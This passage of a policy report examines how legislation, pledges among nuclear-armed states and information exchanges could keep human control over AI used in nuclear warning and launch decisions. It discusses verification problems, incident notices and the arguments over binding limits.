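The bills themselves support one criticism of detailed rules, that a general rule about military AI can push a nuclear program office in the wrong direction. Coons and Reed would require tests confirming that engineers can rapidly reprogram an AI system with new data when it misbehaves. That is useful for a drone that keeps mistaking tractors for tanks, but in nuclear warning rapid reprogramming is itself a hazard, and switching the classifier off is usually safer.

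Most legislators also cannot judge a neural network, and only some of their staff have the clearances to see one used in nuclear systems. Legislators need only decide who must judge the network, which questions that person must answer and what happens if the answers are missing. A committee member can see that a certificate gives no figure for missed attacks without knowing how to calculate one. Similarly, members of Congress called for locks on nuclear weapons in 1960 without having to design them.

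Congress's lack of technical knowledge is more dangerous when it writes technical standards into law. An error rate that seemed strict in 2026 might be far too lax by 2029, and a required test might become useless. Congress can avoid this by requiring the Pentagon to set the standards, publish them or share them secretly with the committees, and explain every change. The official who sets a standard should then not be the one who wants to buy the system.

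The slow pace of legislation is a separate problem. The defence act passes once a year, and in 2026 negotiators were still releasing text in December. Basumallik and colleagues suggest holding regular briefings tied to milestones, setting deadlines that allow careful work but little extra time, and having detailed rules on autonomous weapons expire after one or two years. Expiry would force Congress to review the rules before they became obsolete.

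For nuclear command, the expiry date should apply only to the procedures. Testing methods will change, so it may be right to let a rule about them lapse, but the reasons for keeping a launch decision with a person do not depend on which model is best this year. If a ban on AI launch decisions also expired after two years, a delayed defence act or a failed vote like the one in July would be enough to end it, even if no member voted for automated launch.

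## What nuclear states promise one another

No treaty limits AI in nuclear command. The nuclear-armed states have instead issued joint and individual statements that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), governments have found it fairly easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to renouncing one. The wording of the promises also varies, and it determines whether they cover the warning centre or only the leader's final decision.

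### The promises since 2022

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In it they promised human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The US Nuclear Posture Review used almost the same words two months later. The word "informing" could extend the promise to the example launch classifier, but the working paper is not binding and does not define which actions are critical.

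Washington then tried to get more countries to accept this language, with mixed results. The State Department put it into the 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines. The published version leaves it out (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). In May 2024 the American arms control official Paul Dean publicly urged China and Russia to match the three countries' declarations (Torode 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI*). The wording reappeared that year in a voluntary blueprint from a summit in South Korea. Pakistan and the original three countries endorsed the blueprint.

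China has endorsed a narrower principle. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* stresses that it was not a formal agreement. The statement also doesn't cover how decisions are informed or executed, so a leader who ordered a launch because of a false alarm would not breach it.

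Unofficial talks preceded the presidents' statement. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held a Track II dialogue, in which experts meet without negotiating for their governments. The participants found early on that they lacked shared definitions, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms and published it in August 2024. They also agreed on human control of nuclear launch decisions, according to the transcript of a panel discussion (Brookings, 2025). The experts may not have given the presidents the idea, since Washington had already been asking Beijing for such a statement.

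On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It urges the nuclear states to adopt and publish policies under which systems that integrate AI "will remain subject to human control and oversight" and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution goes further than the Biden-Xi affirmation because it covers the whole command system and calls on states to put the principle into practice. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and this one addresses only states "that have not yet done so", so a government can answer that its existing policy is enough.

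The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to fail. According to Kimball, the five nuclear states that the treaty recognises forced out every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The final draft only called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue".

Governments' individual reports to the conference were more informative. In its report, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. This promise is the clearest evidence that the Trump administration has kept the 2022 commitment, and it is broader than the defence official's statement during the dispute with Anthropic. Russia, which had made no clear commitment before, reported that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear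 forces. France cited the 2022 pledge. Counting India's February 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now endorsed some version of human control.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between the US and Chinese governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Shortly before that meeting, the Center for a New American Security (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and to hand discussion of AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts.

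Xi's state visit to Washington that September produced more modest results. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the American name for the AI dialogue is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese list does not connect AI with nuclear weapons or specify what counts as an incident.

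Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He also said the agreement meant that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. The journalist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in December that China's account did call for keeping AI "always under human control", a general principle that does not mention military operations.

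Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 understanding because it covers conventional war, but weaker because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. He did not mention nuclear weapons, although a nuclear strike would be a major military operation. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A treasury secretary has no role in nuclear command, so officers have little reason to treat his television interview as guidance. The presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where they could put the agreement in writing.

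| Date | Parties | What they affirmed | Covers information for the leader? | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes, if the action is critical | Working paper |
| November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Separate accounts of a meeting |
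| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | A request for published policies on human control of command systems | Probably | Recommendation |
| May 2026 | United States, Russia and France, separately | A human in the loop, or a decisive human role | Yes in the American and French reports, unclear in the Russian | National reports |
| September 2026 | United States, China | Talks on AI risks and a channel for incidents | No | Summit understanding |
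| November 2026 | United States, China, according to Bessent | A human involved in major military operations | Unclear | Spoken account |

None of the six is legally binding. India and Pakistan, whose leaders may have the least time to judge a warning, have no known joint commitment on AI, though each has separately endorsed human control.

### Why a promise about software is hard to verify

Older arms control dealt mostly with physical objects. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, American and Russian inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. To cheat after the inspectors left, a country had to move heavy equipment, which satellites might detect. But a technician can replace a program in minutes with no visible sign outside the building.

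Suppose two states agree to keep machine-learning classifiers out of nuclear warning, and each lets the other inspect its warning centre. The inspectors first need to know that they have been shown every computer that contributes to a warning, including any at distant radar sites. They then need to read the code and confirm that it is the code in use. They can partly check this by computing a short digital fingerprint of the program, which changes if anyone alters even one character, and comparing it at the next visit. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the file on the disk is the same. The centre could run a different program between visits, or run the classifier in another building and send its scores over a data link.

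Frequent updates make this worse. If the centre installs a security fix every month, the fingerprint changes every month for an innocent reason, and the inspectors must either examine each new version or take the host's word for what changed.

More thorough inspections reveal more information that an attacker could use. A foreign government with a copy of the classifier could test decoys against it until one fooled it every time. Even without the code, inspectors could learn which sensors the centre relies on, how long an assessment takes and which buildings an attacker would have to destroy. A state that was keeping its promise might still refuse access for these reasons, so a refusal would be weak evidence of cheating.

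Human control is even harder to inspect than software. A visitor to an exercise could watch two officers turn their keys, but could not see whether the leader had any basis for questioning the computer's assessment. The Federation of American Scientists memo on AI risk warns that countries may have no way to verify that others keep nuclear weapons under human control.

A ban on physical connections might be easier to check than a ban on certain kinds of code. Kimball proposes "firebreaks", barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use. For example, algorithms that help with warning should have no physical connection to launch systems. Inspectors can look for a cable more easily than they can interpret a neural network, although they would still have to be sure that no second cable existed. The firebreak would protect well against a program that launched missiles, but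 it would not stop an officer from reading a false alarm on one screen and reporting it by telephone.

Because of these difficulties, Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, trusts limits that a state imposes on itself more than limits it would have to verify in other states.

### What states could exchange instead

A government can give a rival useful information without giving it access to a warning centre. Brookings recommends a dialogue in which each side describes how it identifies, evaluates and reduces a particular risk, and regularly updates the other. It calls this "not a negotiation at all". Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) goes further, arguing that cooperative agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Exchanging information could be a first step towards such agreements, since two states can't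 agree on a safeguard until each knows what the other means by it.

Definitions would be the easiest thing for nuclear states to exchange. The Track II glossary gives the United States and China a start, but the meaning of "human control" remains unsettled. Russia has opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. The objection is correct, though it also suits a state that wants few limits. A better definition would describe observable acts, such as "a named officer must confirm the alert before the system sends it". That would at least distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop, which the phrase "human involvement" does not.

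A failed agreement on cyber espionage shows the danger of vague terms. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* points out that neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A promise not to use AI "irresponsibly" in nuclear command would fail for the same reason.

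States could also exchange short lists of uses they rule out. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS consider a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and want both countries to weigh the benefits of AI too. They suggest breaking nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, assessing the risk at each and looking for red lines that both sides accept. Automated launch would be an obvious use to exclude. Kimball would also exclude using AI to select nuclear targets, including revising them during a nuclear war. That would be more contentious because it raises the same problems of definition as the American bills.

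An exclusion list lets a state make promises about AI without revealing how it does use it. The United States could promise that no program will authenticate a launch order without two people, and China would learn nothing about American warning software. But negotiations over the list could be revealing. If one side accepted nine proposed exclusions and refused the tenth, the other would suspect, perhaps wrongly, that it had a secret project.

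Describing approval procedures would help more with the problems AI causes in warning and planning. Each state could report which official must approve an AI tool, whether that official's office also wants the tool, what kinds of tests it must pass and what triggers a new approval. Kimball wants nuclear states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on the AI-assisted tools they use and the measures they take against the risks. The Arms Control Association also calls for independent audits. States would more readily accept reporting on procedures than on tools, because a list of tools could help an attacker.

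This exchange may be easier for AI than for a secret weapon. Perry World House argues that because much of AI comes from private companies, some of the standards and testing practices are already public, so governments can refer to them in an agreement. Two states could promise to follow the same published method for testing how crews respond to wrong advice, without revealing the results. However, the United States could not fully describe its approval procedure for a warning classifier, because no public rule assigns some of the decisions to anyone. Having to send China a description might force the Pentagon to choose an official to make those decisions.

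Incident notices have the best near-term prospects because the channel agreed in September could carry them. The two governments would have to decide what to report. A narrow rule seems best, requiring a state to tell its rival at once if a software fault causes it to move forces in a way the rival could detect. Under such a rule, Washington would have explained why fighters were in the air or bomber crews had started their engines during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. A wider duty to report every fault would fail because no government will tell an adversary which decoys fool its sensors.

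A serious danger of such notices is that a state preparing a real attack could describe its bombers' movements as a software error. The receiving state should therefore treat a notice as only one piece of evidence, check it against its own sensors and decide beforehand to keep monitoring whatever a notice says. The two sides should also test the channel regularly, or the staff who receive the first message might not know what to do with it.

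Joint exercises could uncover such problems. Officers and officials from two countries might work through a crisis in which one side's classifier reports missiles and its operators disagree. Each team would write down what it believed and what it would do, first without an incident notice and then with one. Comparing the answers might show that a notice meant to reassure had alarmed its readers. The scenario should use fictional countries and software, because using real procedures would reveal to each side how the other behaves under pressure. The Track II participants have held 14 rounds of talks and could try the exercise before serving officers do.

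Any such exchange has to continue when relations are bad. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) credits mutual interest rather than trust with keeping the Track II dialogue going through periods of tension. Governments have the same interest, since none wants a war caused by a fault in another's software. Talks among all five NPT nuclear states would be slower because, as Kimball notes, they have very different forces and strategies. He would have the United States hold separate talks with Russia and China alongside any larger negotiation.

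### Whether a promise changes a decision at home

The joint promises have had little visible effect on the rules that program managers and testers follow. The United States offers the best evidence because it publishes the most. The 2022 wording went into the posture review, but the working paper described it as "consistent with long-standing policy", so the promise mostly restated existing policy. Section 1638 of the defence act, which became law a month after Biden met Xi, also only states a policy. No known public directive or test requirement turns either text into a duty for a particular official.

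Nothing in the 2024 understanding would stop the example classifier project, and no official has been appointed to decide whether the 2022 pledge covers it. Because a political promise to another government is not a statute, it would not clearly limit the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board. Breaking the promise could have diplomatic consequences, but the board's published instructions do not require it to ask the State Department about them.

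AI adoption has continued alongside the promises. In March 2026 Admiral Correll told a House committee that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" for analysing large amounts of data. Two months later the United States assured the NPT conference that a human would remain in the loop for informing the president. Both statements can be true because a human can pass on information that software has selected. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Shanahan repeated his warning about this indirect influence. He called the Biden-Xi agreement an important starting point and hoped that Trump and Xi would begin the harder work of turning it into concrete measures. Nothing published after their two autumn meetings sets out such measures for nuclear weapons.

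Other nuclear states have published less than the United States. Britain, France, China, Russia, India and Pakistan have all endorsed human control, but none is known to have published a directive, test standard or law that puts it into practice for AI in nuclear command. Secret instructions may exist. The UN resolution asks states to publish such policies, which would let outsiders compare them with what the states have promised.

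A promise would have more effect if it specified a domestic duty. For example, two governments could each promise to require the outside signature suggested earlier for AI on nuclear warning displays. Beijing could not check whether the Pentagon complied, but Congress could, and an American official who refused to sign could cite the commitment. A promise to test crews by inserting false alarms would similarly give testers a reason to demand time on the warning centre's schedule.

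### The argument over binding limits

Opponents of a binding agreement argue mainly that it would restrain the honest side. If the United States accepted a ban on warning classifiers, congressional staff, auditors, courts or journalists might expose a violation. China has no known outside body that could do this, so the same text could bind Washington much more tightly than Beijing. Su and colleagues, in their report for SIPRI, expect states to remain inclined to deepen their use of AI because it might give them a strategic advantage, and fear of falling behind may push them further. A government that also suspects its rival of cheating will find it hard to keep its own promise.

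A binding text could also block useful tools. If a trained model reduced false alarms, banning it would make both countries less safe. Governments may not yet know which uses they will regret giving up. Perry World House acknowledges that states want to stay flexible early in a technology's adoption, and that rapid change could make agreements short-lived. But it considers these obstacles overstated, because how fast armed forces absorb AI matters more for an agreement than how fast companies improve it, and armed forces absorb new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years.

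The best reply to the objection that a pledge would restrain only one side is that states have their own reasons to keep a person in charge of a launch. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely ever to hand the decision to a machine, because its leader would give up personal power and risk a catastrophic mistake. If that is right, the United States would lose nothing by renouncing automated launch. It would not want such a system anyway, and its submarines could still retaliate even if China secretly built one.

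Few leaders want to automate nuclear launch, which makes a binding ban easier to accept but also less valuable. The ban would still have some value in unusual cases. A future leader might want to automate a threat to make it more believable, as in the British survey experiments, or a military might slowly remove people from a backup system. A treaty would give officials and allies a clear reason to object. It could not stop a determined leader, and breaking it openly might even make the threat more frightening.

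The reply does not work for warning and planning, because armed forces want AI there. An unverified promise cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may reassure a state that would adopt AI only because it fears its rival is doing so. Even then the promise is weak evidence, because a state that planned to adopt AI would also want its rival to wait. A description of approval procedures is somewhat better evidence, because officials would have to keep a false one consistent over years of meetings and might have to answer questions about it.

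These differences favour separate commitments for separate uses. The nuclear states could accept a binding ban on launch without a human order, even without inspections, since each has its own reasons to comply. For launch classifiers, they would do better to exchange procedures and incident notices and let each government decide whether the tool makes its own warning more reliable. A government has little reason to buy a classifier just because a rival uses one, or to reject one that has passed its tests just because a rival has promised not to use one.
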